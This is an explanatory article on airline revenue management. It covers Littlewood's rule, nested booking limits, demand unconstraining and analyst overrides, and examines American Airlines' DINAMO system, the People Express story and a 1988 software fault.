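# Airline revenue management: automated booking limits and the analysts who override them

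## How airlines decide how many seats to sell at each fare

Airline revenue management is the practice of deciding how many seats to sell at each fare, and when, to maximize revenue from a flight or a whole network. This is why two passengers in the same row may have paid very different prices for identical seats. Airlines called the practice yield management in the 1980s. Software has made most of these decisions since then, but airlines still employ analysts who correct its forecasts and sometimes overrule its results. It is hard to measure how much revenue the software earns and how much the analysts add.

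Airlines need software to set booking limits because no staff could set them all by hand. According to *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005), a large airline can run thousands of flights a day, serve hundreds of thousands of origin-destination pairs, sell tickets for each pair at dozens of prices, and have to set limits for flights on each of the next several hundred days.

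A seat is also perishable. If it is empty when the aircraft leaves, it earns nothing. Carrying one more passenger costs very little, because the airline pays for the aircraft, the crew and most of the fuel either way. The airline cannot easily change the number of seats either. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) examined 300,000 flights of one large US airline and found that only 2 percent changed capacity. Because supply and cost are both nearly fixed, the airline's main choice is whom to sell to.

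That choice is hard because the customers who pay most tend to book last. Holidaymakers plan early and care about price, while business travelers often learn of a trip only a week or two ahead and will pay more to take it. Airlines reinforce the pattern by sorting tickets into fare classes, each with its own price and conditions, which they open and close separately. The cheaper classes commonly require purchase 7, 14 or 21 days ahead. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, average prices rose by more than 70 percent over the last 120 days before departure.

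In the early 1970s, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), a forerunner of British Airways, offered discounted "earlybird" fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead, and had to decide how many seats to hold back for later customers willing to pay full fare (McGill and van Ryzin, *Revenue Management*, 1999). Holding too few meant turning some of those customers away, while holding too many meant flying with empty seats that could have been sold at a discount. Holding back a fixed percentage on every flight did not work, because booking patterns varied with the route, season, day and hour.

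Two common measures of a flight's performance are load factor, the share of seats with a passenger in them, and yield, the revenue per passenger for each mile flown. An airline can fill every seat by selling cheaply, but the yield will be poor. Selling only at full fare raises the yield and leaves seats empty. Ken Littlewood, who worked in BOAC's operations research team, proposed in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005) that the airline should maximize the flight's revenue instead of passenger numbers or average price. Airline systems still use a rule that follows from this idea.

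### Littlewood's rule

Take a flight with two fares, and suppose all the discount customers arrive before any of the full-fare customers. A discount customer asks for a seat while x seats remain. Selling brings in the low fare for certain. Refusing brings in the high fare, but only if at least x full-fare customers turn up later, since otherwise that last seat stays empty. The airline should therefore refuse as long as

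high fare × P(full-fare demand ≥ x) > low fare

and sell otherwise. The left side shrinks as x grows, because a 40th full-fare customer is less likely than a 10th. So there is one crossing point, and the number of seats up to that point is the protection level: the seats the airline holds back for customers who pay more. Subtracting it from the capacity gives the booking limit, the most seats the airline may sell at the discount.

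Suppose an aircraft has 100 seats and the fares are $400 and $160. Forecast full-fare demand is normally distributed with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10. Dividing 160 by 400 gives a cut-off probability of 0.40, so a seat is worth holding while the chance of selling it at $400 exceeds 40 percent. The first pair of figures in the table uses this forecast, and the second pair uses a mean of 36.

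| Seat held back | Chance of a $400 sale (mean 30) | Expected revenue | Chance of a $400 sale (mean 36) | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 84% | $337 | 95% | $378 |
| 30th | 50% | $200 | 73% | $290 |
| 32nd | 42% | $168 | 66% | $262 |
| 33rd | 38% | $153 | 62% | $247 |
| 38th | 21% | $85 | 42% | $168 |
| 39th | 18% | $74 | 38% | $153 |

With mean full-fare demand of 30, the expected revenue from protecting the 32nd seat is $168, but for the 33rd it is only $153, less than the $160 discount fare. The airline therefore protects 32 seats and sets the discount limit at 68. For normally distributed demand, van Ryzin and Talluri give a shortcut in which the number of protected seats is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z depends only on the ratio of the fares. Here z is about 0.25, which gives 32.5, rounded down to 32. When the discount fare is less than half the full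 fare, the airline protects more seats than it expects to sell at the full fare. At a discount fare of $240, it would protect only 27.

If discount customers are plentiful, the airline earns about $21,500 a flight on average under this policy, with about 95 passengers aboard. If it sold all 100 seats at $160 to the first customers to book, it would earn $16,000.

Now suppose an analyst learns of a trade fair at the destination and raises the forecast mean by 20 percent, to 36, without changing the standard deviation. Protection rises to 38 seats and the discount limit falls to 62. Although the analyst changed only the forecast, the customer who would have bought the 63rd discount ticket now finds that the $160 fare is gone and the cheapest seat costs $400.

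The analyst's change gives up six discount sales, worth $960. If demand averages 36, those six seats bring in about $1,247 at the full fare, a gain of $287. If the trade fair makes no difference and the mean is still 30, they bring in about $705, a loss of $255. The analyst therefore needs to be right a little less than half the time to break even. Either result is only about 1 percent of the flight's revenue. Revenue varies by chance from one departure to the next, with a standard deviation of about $2,600, so the outcome of one flight can't show whether the decision was good.

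The derivation assumes that all requests for cheaper fares arrive before requests for more expensive ones, and that demand for each fare does not depend on which other fares are open. In real markets, these requests overlap in time. Some customers who would have paid $400 buy the $160 ticket when it is open, and a few who wanted the $160 ticket pay more when it is closed. Van Ryzin and Talluri regard the strict order of arrival as a reasonable approximation, and something of a worst case, but they call the assumption about demand a weakness.

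### More than two fares, and more tickets than seats

Real flights have more than two fare classes; the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied used about a dozen. Systems use approximations to extend Littlewood's rule to more than two classes, and the best known is EMSRb (expected marginal seat revenue, version b). The resulting limits are almost always nested, meaning that a more expensive class can use every seat open to the cheaper ones.

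In an example from van Ryzin and Talluri, an airline has 30 seats to sell at $100, $75 and $50. If it split them into separate blocks of 12, 10 and 8, it would turn away the thirteenth $100 customer even if $50 seats were still on sale. Nested limits avoid this by capping bookings at 8 in the $50 class, 18 in the $50 and $75 classes together, and 30 in all. The corresponding protection levels are 12 seats for the $100 class and 22 for the $100 and $75 classes combined.

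The capacity in these calculations is often larger than the number of physical seats. Some passengers cancel late or don't show up, so airlines overbook, selling more tickets than the aircraft can carry. *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, from the operations research society INFORMS, traces mathematical models of overbooking to the late 1950s, before revenue management existed, when passengers could miss a flight without penalty. The airline weighs the cost of an empty seat against the cost of compensating a passenger it has to leave behind. If it authorizes 103 bookings on the 100-seat flight and still protects 32, the discount limit rises from 68 to 71. At the airline in Hortaçsu and colleagues' study, the median number of extra seats the department was willing to sell was one.

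### What sales records leave out

Airlines set booking limits using a forecast of demand. The obvious source for that forecast is past bookings, but the airline's own limits distort those records. Statisticians call such data censored, because bookings show how many people wanted a fare only until its class closed. If 90 people wanted the $160 ticket and the limit was 68, the records show 68 bookings.

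If an airline treats recorded sales as true demand, the error grows with each forecast. Suppose discount customers always fill their 68 seats in the example, leaving 32 for the $400 fare. On a day when 40 people want the $400 fare, the airline records only 32 sales. Over many flights, recorded sales average about 27, though true demand averages 30. With an average of 27 and the same standard deviation, Littlewood's rule protects only 29 seats. The next recorded average then falls to about 25.5, and the rule protects 28. Price, Fowkes and Hopman (2017), in *Gaussian Processes for Demand Unconstraining*, warn that ignoring the problem can cause total revenue to spiral down in a similar way.

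Unconstraining means estimating how many people wanted a fare from records that stop when the fare closed. Price and colleagues survey the methods. The crudest discards every flight that hit its limit, which can make the estimate too low or too high. Another takes comparable flights where the class stayed open, averages their bookings over the same days before departure, and adds that average to the bookings on the flight that closed. Perhaps the most widely used method is expectation maximization. It starts from a guess at the mean and spread of demand, replaces each capped record with the demand expected given that it reached at least the cap, recalculates the mean and spread, and repeats until the figures settle. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) points out that such methods need a history of when each class was open as well as what it sold.

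Most of these methods treat demand for each fare class as independent of demand for the others. A traveler who finds the $160 fare closed and pays $400 may then be counted twice, as a full-fare sale and as part of the estimated unmet demand for discount fares. Methods that model such choices exist, but Price and colleagues report that airlines had not widely adopted them. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) still describes censoring as a complication for airline forecasters. Censoring also limits what anyone can prove about a forecast afterwards, because no record shows the true demand for a flight that closed its discount fares.

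### Where a person can step in

A forecasting program takes past bookings, adjusts them for demand that went unrecorded because a fare was closed, and predicts demand for each future flight and fare. An optimizer combines that forecast with the fares and the capacity to set booking limits. Many network systems instead use bid prices, which are the minimum revenue the airline will accept for a seat. The reservation system applies these controls to each request, and the resulting sales are added to the booking history used for later forecasts.

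The optimizer calculates booking limits in advance because requests arrive too quickly for the reservation system to calculate them each time. McGill and van Ryzin cite a 1995 report of five thousand transactions a second at peak times, each needing an answer within milliseconds. The reservation system only checks whether a fare class is open.

People can intervene at several points in this chain. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2019) reports that, to deal with unusual demand, airline and railway analysts examine booking patterns by hand and use intuition to decide whether and how to change the recorded data, the forecast or the booking limits. For instance, an analyst might remove a strike week from the history so that it does not lower next year's forecast. *Decision biases in revenue management revisited* (Cleophas,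 2022) also describes industry systems that let people override both the inputs and the outputs of the calculation.

A forecast adjustment, such as the trade-fair correction, changes the demand forecast, from which the optimizer then calculates new limits. In some systems such adjustments are routine. At the US airline, analysts revised forecasts at seven-day intervals, and Hortaçsu and colleagues note that only these revisions accounted for the season or the particular departure date. An output override directly changes a booking limit, a bid price or the availability of a fare class, regardless of the forecast.

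An override and a forecast adjustment can look identical to a customer on the day an analyst makes them. Setting the discount limit to 62 has the same effect as raising the forecast to 36. The results differ if something else changes, such as the airline swapping in an aircraft with 120 seats. After the forecast adjustment, the optimizer still protects 38 seats and raises the discount limit to 82. After the override, the limit stays at 62 until someone raises it, and the airline holds back 58 seats for about 36 expected customers. An override lets the analyst know exactly what will be on sale, whereas the effect of a forecast adjustment depends on the fares and on how uncertain the forecast is. But an override leaves no revised forecast to compare with demand later. It also cuts off bookings that would have shown how many people wanted the cheaper fare, so the next forecast has to estimate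 them.

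## American Airlines against People Express, 1985 to 1987

The best-known story about revenue management is that American Airlines used it to defeat People Express, but the story's dates do not fit together well. People Express was a no-frills carrier that began flying from Newark, New Jersey, in 1981 and had disappeared by February 1987. In the popular version, American's yield management software let it match People Express's fares without losing money, and People Express, which had no such software, failed. INFORMS's *Revenue Management in the Era of Social Networking* (2010) tells it this way, comparing American to a poker player who had worked out the odds. If the story is right, it is strong evidence of the software's value.

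### Surplus seats and a cheap competitor

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, had to approve any change in a US airline's routes or fares. American was already looking for ways to fill the seats that went unsold on many of its flights. Robert Crandall, an executive who later ran the airline, saw that filling them would cost almost nothing. INFORMS, in its history of the field, dates American's first Super Saver fare to 1977, before either deregulation or People Express. The fare was cheap, but passengers had to book 30 days ahead and stay over the weekend. American chose these conditions because business travelers, who book late and want to be home by Friday night, could rarely meet them.

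The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 let airlines set their own fares and let new airlines enter the market. Donald Burr founded People Express to take advantage of this. It started with three aircraft on routes that larger airlines had neglected, such as Newark to Buffalo and Newark to Norfolk. *The Rise and Fall of People Express* (Taylor, 1986) describes pilots taking turns loading baggage and passengers paying $3 to check a bag. In 1985 the airline spent 5.28 cents to fly a passenger one mile, against an industry average of 8.6 cents, according to TIME's *Air Pocket in the Revolution* (1986). Its traffic grew from 1 million passengers in 1981 to nearly 12 million in 1985.

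People Express had two fares on most routes, peak and off-peak. This separated customers to some extent, since people who care most about price are more willing to travel at awkward hours. But on any one flight, a consultant who decided to travel the day before paid the same as a student who had planned the trip for months.

### The fares of January 1985

In January 1985 American announced its Ultimate Super Saver fares, which cut prices by up to 70 percent on more than 2,400 routes from February 18. TIME's *Sky Wars* gives the new one-way fare from New York to Chicago as $69, against a full fare of $268. Seven other airlines matched the cuts within 24 hours. Passengers had to book at least 30 days ahead, buy a round trip, stay a Saturday night and accept a steep cancellation fee, according to the historian Guillaume Yon's *Marketplace Engineers at Work*, which draws on interviews with 50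 of the engineers and scientists who built airline systems.

The New York–Chicago fares show why American needed the conditions. Suppose a 100-seat flight normally carries 50 people at $268 and earns $13,400. If American filled every seat at $69, it would earn $6,900, about half as much. If it kept its 50 full-fare passengers and sold only the empty seats at $69, it would earn $16,850. Each full-fare traveler who switched to the discount would cost American $199, almost three times what a new $69 passenger brings in.

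Conditions on discount fares could not protect that revenue on their own. Some business travelers met them, and in 1981 an industry executive told the Christian Science Monitor's *Fare wars aloft* that airlines were worried about losing business travelers to supersaver fares. Leisure travelers who booked early could also fill a popular flight, so American had to limit the number of discount seats. With a discount fare of $69 and a full fare of $268, Littlewood's rule would hold back a seat whenever the chance of selling it at full fare was above 26 percent. The number of discount seats could therefore range from many on a quiet flight to hardly any on a busy one.

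American could therefore advertise a low fare across its network while selling few seats at that price on its busiest flights. In 1987, the Los Angeles Times' *Wading Through 'Wacko' Airline Prices* explained to readers that "subject to availability" in the advertisements referred to these limits. A 1 p.m. flight might offer half its seats at a low fare, but travelers often had to book cheap seats at popular hours weeks or months ahead.

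People Express had trouble competing with these fares. In April 1985 it announced that one-way tickets from Newark to Los Angeles or the San Francisco area would rise to $149 off-peak and $199 at peak times. American and United were selling restricted tickets to the same places for as little as $139, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline's 2nd Increase of 1985 Due in June* (1985). People Express still had the lowest unrestricted fares, but many of its core customers, leisure travelers, didn't mind the restrictions.

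### Two years of results

People Express made money in the spring of 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *People Express Takes Record Loss* (1986), and had its heaviest losses the following year. The table gives its results for the periods that press reports cover. Results from late 1985 onward include Frontier Airlines, a Denver carrier that People Express bought for about $300 million. The figures for early 1985 and the third quarter of 1986 come from subtracting known quarters from longer totals.

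| Period | Result | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $10.4 million profit | Buys 50 aircraft from Braniff, a failed airline |
| 1984 | $1.7 million profit, despite a $9 million loss in the last quarter | Moves into larger airlines' cities |
| January–March 1985 | About $19 million loss | American's new fares start on February 18 |
| April–June 1985 | $13 million profit | First full quarter of the new fares |
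| October–December 1985 | $32.4 million loss | Buys Frontier |
| January–March 1986 | $58 million loss | Fare wars across the industry |
| April–June 1986 | $74.5 million loss | Burr seeks a buyer for all or part of the company |
| July–September 1986 | About $113 million loss | Frontier shuts down |

By the summer of 1986, People Express was giving up its original approach. Stars and Stripes reported in *People Express to Cut Back Flights* (1986) that the airline dropped five cities, changed its price structure, and began charging passengers 50 percent for canceling, changing or not using an advance-purchase discount ticket. Its rivals had used similar ticket conditions against it.

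In October 1986 the Transportation Department allowed Texas Air, the parent company of Continental Airlines, to buy People Express and Frontier's remaining assets for $298 million. By then People Express could not pay its bills. Texas Air had advanced it $10 million towards an overdue interest payment of $13.4 million, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Texas Air wins OK from US to buy out ailing People Express*. Texas Air completed the purchase in late December 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Continental to Absorb 2 Other Texas Air Units* (1987), and merged the airline into Continental on February 1, 1987.

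### Did yield management destroy it?

The popular account rests mainly on Burr's own testimony. In a statement quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, Burr said the company was "profitable from the day we started" until American introduced the Ultimate Super Savers, after which it began losing $50 million a month. As the founder, Burr knew the business better than any outside analyst, but also had a reason to attribute the company's downfall to a rival's new tactic rather than to its own decisions.

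The reported results do not support the statement. People Express lost $9 million in the last quarter of 1984, before American announced the fares. It lost another $20 million to $25 million in January and February 1985, though the fares took effect only on February 18. It returned to profit in the first full quarter after they took effect. Even in its worst reported quarter, in the summer of 1986, it lost an average of about $38 million a month.

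At the time, People Express instead blamed its own growth. "The expansion has hit us," a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times in April 1985. The airline had bought aircraft faster than it could fill them. Its load factor fell from a high of 75 percent in 1983 to an average of 60 percent in the first part of 1986, and it needed about 65 percent to break even. Burr told TIME in 1986, "Right now we're simply offering more than the public wants."

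People Express also used the extra aircraft to enter Chicago, Dallas and Atlanta, which brought it into competition with United, American and Delta. Those airlines were strong there and would match its fares however low it went. Taylor argues that once the fares were equal, People Express had to compete with their reservation systems, their ticketing agreements with other carriers and their frequent-flier programs. A passenger choosing between two similar fares would usually take the airline that served a meal and checked a bag for free.

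Buying Frontier made People Express's losses much worse. Frontier was already in a fare war with Continental and United in Denver when People Express bought it. People Express ended Frontier's free food, and business travelers moved to Continental, which matched the fares and still served food. Frontier cost People Express $10 million a month for nearly nine months, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The people at People Express say 'bye to a dream*. At that rate, Frontier accounted for about $60 million, or 45%, of the $132.5 million that the group lost in the first half of 1986.

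Debt left People Express little time to recover. The Christian Science Monitor's *The turbulence People Express flew into* (1986) put the debt at between $800 million and $1 billion, against roughly $80 million in cash. An airline that owed less could have parked aircraft, closed routes and waited for fares to rise.

These causes are hard to separate from American's fares. An airline's seats can go empty because it bought too many aircraft or because a competitor took its passengers. Even the Frontier purchase was partly a response to the big airlines, since Burr told employees it would give the company the "critical mass" to survive competition with them. The discounts probably did real damage, especially on long routes, where People Express had to cut its own fares in early 1985. But several other airlines offered them too, and Continental and Piedmont were undercutting or matching People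 Express on other routes.

The other airlines' results also fit the popular account poorly. In the first quarter of 1986, the 30 largest US carriers had operating losses of $664 million, their worst quarter yet. A consultant quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *1st Quarter Worst Ever for U.S. Airlines, Report Says* (1986) blamed the fare wars. Traffic had risen 11 percent, but yields had fallen 9 percent. United lost $103 million, TWA $170 million and Pan Am $118 million, though all three had matched American's discounts the year before. American made $4.2 million. It may have been better at deciding which seats to sell cheaply, but the airlines also differed in their costs and routes, and American's profit was too small to show that those decisions made the difference.

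People Express lacked the tools to copy what American was doing. TIME reported that People Express's rivals had reservation systems that reached at least 20,000 travel agents and let them offer many discounts with conditions attached. People Express sold few tickets in advance and often overbooked. An airline with few advance bookings has little evidence, a month before departure, of how many late customers to expect, and so has little basis for setting a booking limit. Still, much of the advantage that reporters described in 1986 came from selling tickets through agents, which a carrier could have done without software for calculating how many seats to protect.

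### Who decided how many cheap seats to sell?

American did not have a complete automated system when it launched the fares. According to INFORMS's history, the airline introduced a calculation for splitting seats between two fare classes in 1982, but its DINAMO system, which forecast demand and calculated how many seats to allocate, was fully working only in 1988. People Express had disappeared in 1987, so the finished system cannot have put it out of business, although INFORMS credits DINAMO with doing so. Parts of the system may well have been in use earlier.

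That calculation did not cover everything the job involved by 1985. Yon describes at least three coach fares on each flight by then: the full fare, the Super Saver and the Ultimate Super Saver. Passengers connecting through American's hubs had their own set of fares and competed with local passengers for the same seats. American had hired hundreds of analysts, who each had a set of flights and decided how many seats to offer at each fare, starting about a year before departure. The reservation system, SABRE, recorded every booking, which gave the analysts more data than they could use. Yon says that they were struggling, and that around 1982 or 1983 management had asked the operations research department to automate the work.

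Other airlines were no further ahead. Belobaba's survey of airline practice, *Airline Yield Management An Overview of Seat Inventory Control* (1987), found that seat control depended on human judgment rather than systematic analysis. It is unclear how much American relied on the 1982 calculation in 1985, but analysts evidently made a large share of the decisions.

So if American's discounts helped to bring down People Express, that supports selling a limited number of cheap seats under strict conditions. It is much weaker evidence on whether software sets those limits better than people do, because people were setting many of them in 1985. For the period of the contest, no one appears to have compared revenue from flights that analysts controlled by hand with revenue from similar flights under the later system. American wanted to automate because its new fares had created more decisions than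 hundreds of analysts could make well. The often-quoted estimate that yield management earned American $1.4 billion, associated with *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992), covers a three-year period after People Express had gone.

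## How American Airlines automated its booking limits

Discount fares and hubs both helped overload American's analysts. After deregulation, the airline reorganized its flights around hubs, airports where passengers change planes, and a flight into a hub carried passengers bound for dozens of places.

If everyone on an American flight from Los Angeles to its Dallas hub were going only to Dallas, an analyst would have to divide the coach seats among three fares. But according to Yon, a passenger arriving in Dallas in the mid-1980s could connect to more than 30 other flights, each with at least three coach fares of its own. Thirty connections with three fares each, plus the three fares to Dallas, make 93 combinations of itinerary and fare competing for the same seats.

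Comparing even two customers could be difficult. A traveler on a cheap ticket from Los Angeles to Miami, connecting in Dallas, may be worth more to the airline than one paying full fare from Los Angeles to Dallas, especially if the Dallas–Miami flight has many empty seats. To choose between them, an analyst has to consider both fares, how likely each customer is to appear, and how full both flights will be. But an analyst who filled the Los Angeles–Dallas flight with local business travelers would get good results on that flight even if the plane to Miami left half empty.

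The number of flights was a problem too. Suppose an airline runs 2,000 flights a day and sells them 330 days ahead, so that 660,000 departures are on sale at any time. If it has 300 analysts, each looks after 2,200 departures, and spending one minute on each departure would take most of a working week.

The operations research department took on automating this work. According to INFORMS's *History of OR/MS at American Airlines*, the department had 13 people when Thomas Cook became its director in 1982, and they worked on crew schedules as well as revenue management. Five years later it had about 75 people.

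The department's system was DINAMO, short for dynamic inventory and maintenance optimizer. American turned it on in 1986, according to *Marketplace Engineering*, a conference abstract based on 50 interviews with people who built DINAMO and similar systems. Yon and INFORMS date full operation to 1988. Both dates can be right if American introduced the system in stages. That seems likely because it already had a calculation for two fares in 1982.

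### Splitting the problem into three

Ideally, a program would consider every itinerary and fare on every flight at once, along with the chance that each passenger cancels. Smith and colleagues, whom Yon describes as DINAMO's main inventors, explain that this problem was too large and difficult to solve as a whole. They divided it into three smaller problems (overbooking, discount allocation and traffic management) and combined the solutions to set the number of seats on sale.

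The overbooking step sets the total number of reservations to accept. American had studied overbooking since the 1960s. When Marvin Rothstein joined as manager of systems analysis in 1960, some executives said the airline never overbooked deliberately, while others said the whole industry did. INFORMS reports that Rothstein later collected evidence that the practice was indeed industry-wide. By 1967 he and a colleague were presenting American's method at an industry conference.

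Discount allocation divides the total among the fares, using the same reasoning as Littlewood's rule. American's 1982 version handled only two fares and, according to INFORMS, did not nest them. Traffic management is the choice between local and connecting passengers.

A flight from the 1990s shows how the three parts work together. *Airlines Rely on Technology To Manipulate Fare Structure* (McCartney, 1997) describes American's 5:30 p.m. flight from Chicago to Phoenix, which had 125 coach seats and round-trip fares from $238 to $1,404. Four weeks before one departure, American had sold 69 seats, and its computer began to limit the cheaper fares. A week later, it stopped selling fares of $300 or less to customers starting in Chicago. Travelers from New York changing planes in Chicago could still buy advance-purchase fares, because their whole trip cost more and the flights from New York had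 plenty of room.

The day before departure, the flight had 130 bookings for its 125 seats. American still offered five more seats at full fare because it expected 10 passengers to take other flights or not show up. The aircraft left full, and every ticketed passenger who showed up got a seat. This was a single flight described in a newspaper article, so it doesn't show how often the method worked this well.

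Dividing the problem also has a drawback, because the parts affect one another. Passengers with discount tickets are probably less likely to cancel, since they would have to pay a steep fee. The right amount of overbooking therefore depends on how many discount tickets the airline sells, but a program that calculates the overbooking level first has to use an estimate of that number.

### Virtual nesting

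Traffic management was hard to implement because SABRE, the reservation system, recorded bookings by fare class on each flight. If the airline closed the cheapest class from Los Angeles to Dallas, it turned away passengers going on to Miami as well as those stopping in Dallas, even though a Miami passenger might be worth twice as much.

American's solution was virtual nesting, which ranks passengers by their value to a flight instead of by fare class. According to INFORMS, airlines chose it mainly because it required very little change to their existing systems.

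The airline first estimates how much each combination of itinerary and fare is worth to each flight it uses. This value is the fare minus the opportunity cost of the seats on the itinerary's other flights, which is roughly what the airline could expect to earn from those seats if it didn't sell them to this passenger. According to INFORMS, the airline can calculate these costs with a linear program, a standard method for allocating limited resources.

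Suppose a seat from Dallas to Miami has an opportunity cost of $20 on a quiet day, when it would probably stay empty, and $150 on a busy day. A passenger paying $200 to fly from Los Angeles to Miami via Dallas is then worth $180 to the Los Angeles–Dallas flight on the quiet day and $50 on the busy day.

The airline then sorts these values into a few ranges, or buckets. The table uses invented fares and shows the values for the Los Angeles–Dallas flight. Bucket 1 contains values of $250 or more, bucket 2 those from $170 to $249, bucket 3 those from $120 to $169, and bucket 4 everything lower.

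| Itinerary and ticket | Fare | Value if Dallas–Miami is quiet | Bucket | Value if Dallas–Miami is busy | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–Dallas, full fare | $300 | $300 | 1 | $300 | 1 |
| Los Angeles–Dallas, Super Saver | $160 | $160 | 3 | $160 | 3 |
| Los Angeles–Dallas, Ultimate Super Saver | $100 | $100 | 4 | $100 | 4 |
| Los Angeles–Miami, full fare | $450 | $430 | 1 | $300 | 1 |
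| Los Angeles–Miami, Super Saver | $280 | $260 | 1 | $130 | 3 |
| Los Angeles–Miami, Ultimate Super Saver | $200 | $180 | 2 | $50 | 4 |

On the quiet day, the Miami passenger with the cheapest kind of ticket is worth more to the flight than a Dallas passenger with a Super Saver, but on the busy day the same passenger is worth the least of anyone in the table.

The program next forecasts demand for each bucket and calculates nested booking limits, just as it would for fare classes on a single flight.

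When a travel agent requests a trip, the system finds the right bucket on each flight and checks whether it is still open. On the quiet day, the $200 passenger needs a seat in bucket 2 on the flight to Dallas. If a seat on that flight has an opportunity cost of $120, the passenger is worth only $80 to the Miami flight and falls into its cheapest bucket. The Miami flight has seats to spare, so that bucket is probably open and American makes the sale. If the relevant bucket is closed on either flight, the agent cannot book the trip.

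The reservation system can therefore account for the network even though it only checks limits calculated in advance. Yon calls virtual nesting a "hack" and considers it the crucial step in building DINAMO. *Marketplace Engineering* similarly argues that American's researchers worked from the reservation system, booking data and computers they had, rather than trying to solve a pricing model from economics.

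Grouping passengers also makes demand easier to forecast. If 93 combinations of itinerary and fare share 140 seats, each averages only 1.5 passengers per flight, and the number varies widely between departures. A bucket that pools 20 of these combinations averages about 30 passengers, and chance variations partly cancel out.

However, the system treats everyone in a bucket alike. On the quiet day, bucket 1 includes passengers worth $260, $300 and $430 to the flight, and the last seat goes to whoever asks first. Narrower buckets would reduce this problem, but each would have fewer passengers to forecast from. In a mid-1990s article in Airline Business, Gallacher dates virtual nesting to 1986 and quotes Barry Smith, one of DINAMO's inventors, calling it an "approximation" that the limits of reservation systems had made necessary. Later systems dropped the buckets and compared each fare with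 bid prices.

### What was left for the analysts

Before DINAMO, analysts used SABRE to see how quickly a flight was selling at each fare. They compared this with the rate they had expected, then changed the number of seats on offer. Donovan (2005), in *Yield Management in the Airline Industry*, writes that DINAMO automated the search for problems, which analysts then fixed. Their software let them examine a single flight and rerun the optimization, so an analyst could presumably correct a forecast and have the program calculate the new limits.

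This was the first move in airline revenue management from checking every flight to checking exceptions, and it made sense because much of the earlier checking could not have changed anything. Ten months before departure, most flights have few bookings to react to. Another discount ticket is also unlikely to displace anyone on a flight that will leave half empty. An analyst can help more on a flight that will probably fill, or on one where bookings look nothing like the forecast, for example because of a trade fair the program has no record of.

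Donovan, citing another writer, reports that analysts' output rose by 30 percent after DINAMO and that the airline estimated spoilage, meaning seats that leave empty when it could have sold them, at only 3 percent. Donovan gives no earlier figure for spoilage, so the 3 percent does not show how much DINAMO improved it.

It is also unclear how anyone measured output. If output means the number of flights each analyst could manage, 77 analysts could do the work of 100, which is a small saving for a program that calculated limits for the whole network. Analysts may have spent the saved time studying difficult flights more closely, or the exceptions may have been most of their work all along.

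Yon's account doesn't give the share of flights that DINAMO flagged or the share of its limits that analysts then changed, although it draws on interviews with engineers and scientists who built such systems. Donovan's description of the new routine also omits both figures and doesn't explain what made DINAMO flag a flight. These figures would show more about how American divided the work than the 30 percent rise in output, which could have happened whether analysts changed few limits or many.

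The effect on analysts' jobs is just as uncertain. Yon says that American had hundreds of analysts before automation, but gives no number for later years. INFORMS reports that the operations research group grew to about 700 people by 1992. But the group also had other projects, such as crew scheduling, and had begun selling its services to outside clients, including Qantas and Amtrak, so its growth is weak evidence of how many people American employed to manage flights.

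American kept the analyst's job. In July 2025 it advertised for an *Analyst/Sr Analyst, Revenue Management Development* to work in yield management planning. According to another American advertisement, *Analyst/Sr Analyst, Revenue Management Market Analysis*, yield management analysts consider passenger demand and "optimize inventory for each portion of the network".

### The software fault of 1988

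Analysts who check only the flights a program picks out can miss a mistake that it makes everywhere. American had such a fault in 1988. Robert Crandall, by then the airline's chairman, told financial analysts about it, according to a Dallas Morning News report reprinted in the RISKS Digest (1988), an online forum about computer hazards. Early in the second quarter, American had installed new yield management software that stopped selling discount tickets too soon. Customers who asked for a cheap fare were told that American had none, and presumably bought from another airline.

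American took 30 to 60 days to discover the fault, according to a company vice president, and lost up to $50 million in potential revenue. The report does not name the program, but American completed DINAMO the same year, 1988, so the new software may well have been part of DINAMO.

The $50 million figure is uncertain because nobody could count the customers who went elsewhere. Ken Calvert, who posted the report to the forum, distrusted it and objected to the idea of "losses" in "potential" revenue. If the figure is roughly right, the fault cost American about a tenth of the yearly benefit it later claimed for yield management.

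Even a loss that large could have been hard to see on any one flight. If American ran 2,000 flights a day and each lost ticket was worth $100, losing $50 million over 30 to 60 days would mean losing four to eight passengers a flight. A program that flagged flights only when bookings were 20 percent below forecast would have missed the loss on most of them.

The booking records could also have been misleading, because a fare that a program closes too early looks much like one that sold out. American's yield rose 13 percent that quarter, an apparently good result that the fault itself may have contributed to, since turning away customers who want cheap tickets raises the average fare paid by those who remain.

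If analysts had still been checking every flight, someone used to setting limits by hand might have noticed discounts closing early on one flight after another. But an analyst responsible for only part of the network could easily have attributed a few missing passengers per flight to weak demand or a competitor's sale. It is not known whether any analyst noticed the problem or overrode the new limits.

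American found the fault when it compared the number of discount tickets sold in the second quarter with the numbers from earlier quarters. The individual shortfalls were small, but their total across the airline was obvious. Gallacher later used the episode as an example of the danger of technology "running away with" analysts, but also quoted a revenue manager at an unnamed airline who said, "At least they knew they had a problem." American could see the problem because it had sales from before the software change to compare with. If the program had closed discount fares too early from its first day, the earlier sales would have reflected the same error.

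## From limits on single flights to bid prices for a whole network

Few airlines in the 1980s had anything like American's virtual nesting. Most systems calculated booking limits separately for each leg, meaning a single flight between two airports. An analyst can check the limits from one such method, EMSRb, with a forecast and a calculator. In the 1990s some airlines began to use bid prices instead, which take account of connecting passengers across the whole network. Airlines can earn more with bid prices when flights are busy, but analysts can't check a bid price by looking at a single flight.

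### EMSRb

According to Fiig, Isler and colleagues, in *Optimization of mixed fare structures*, Peter Belobaba extended Littlewood's rule to many fares in 1987 and revised the method in 1992 to bring it closer to the best possible answer. The revised version is EMSRb. It turns each decision into a choice between two fares. To decide how many seats to hold back from a class, the airline pools all the more expensive classes into one imaginary class. It adds up their forecast demand, averages their fares (weighting each by its demand), and applies Littlewood's rule. For normally distributed demand,

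protection level = μ + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − next fare ÷ average fare)

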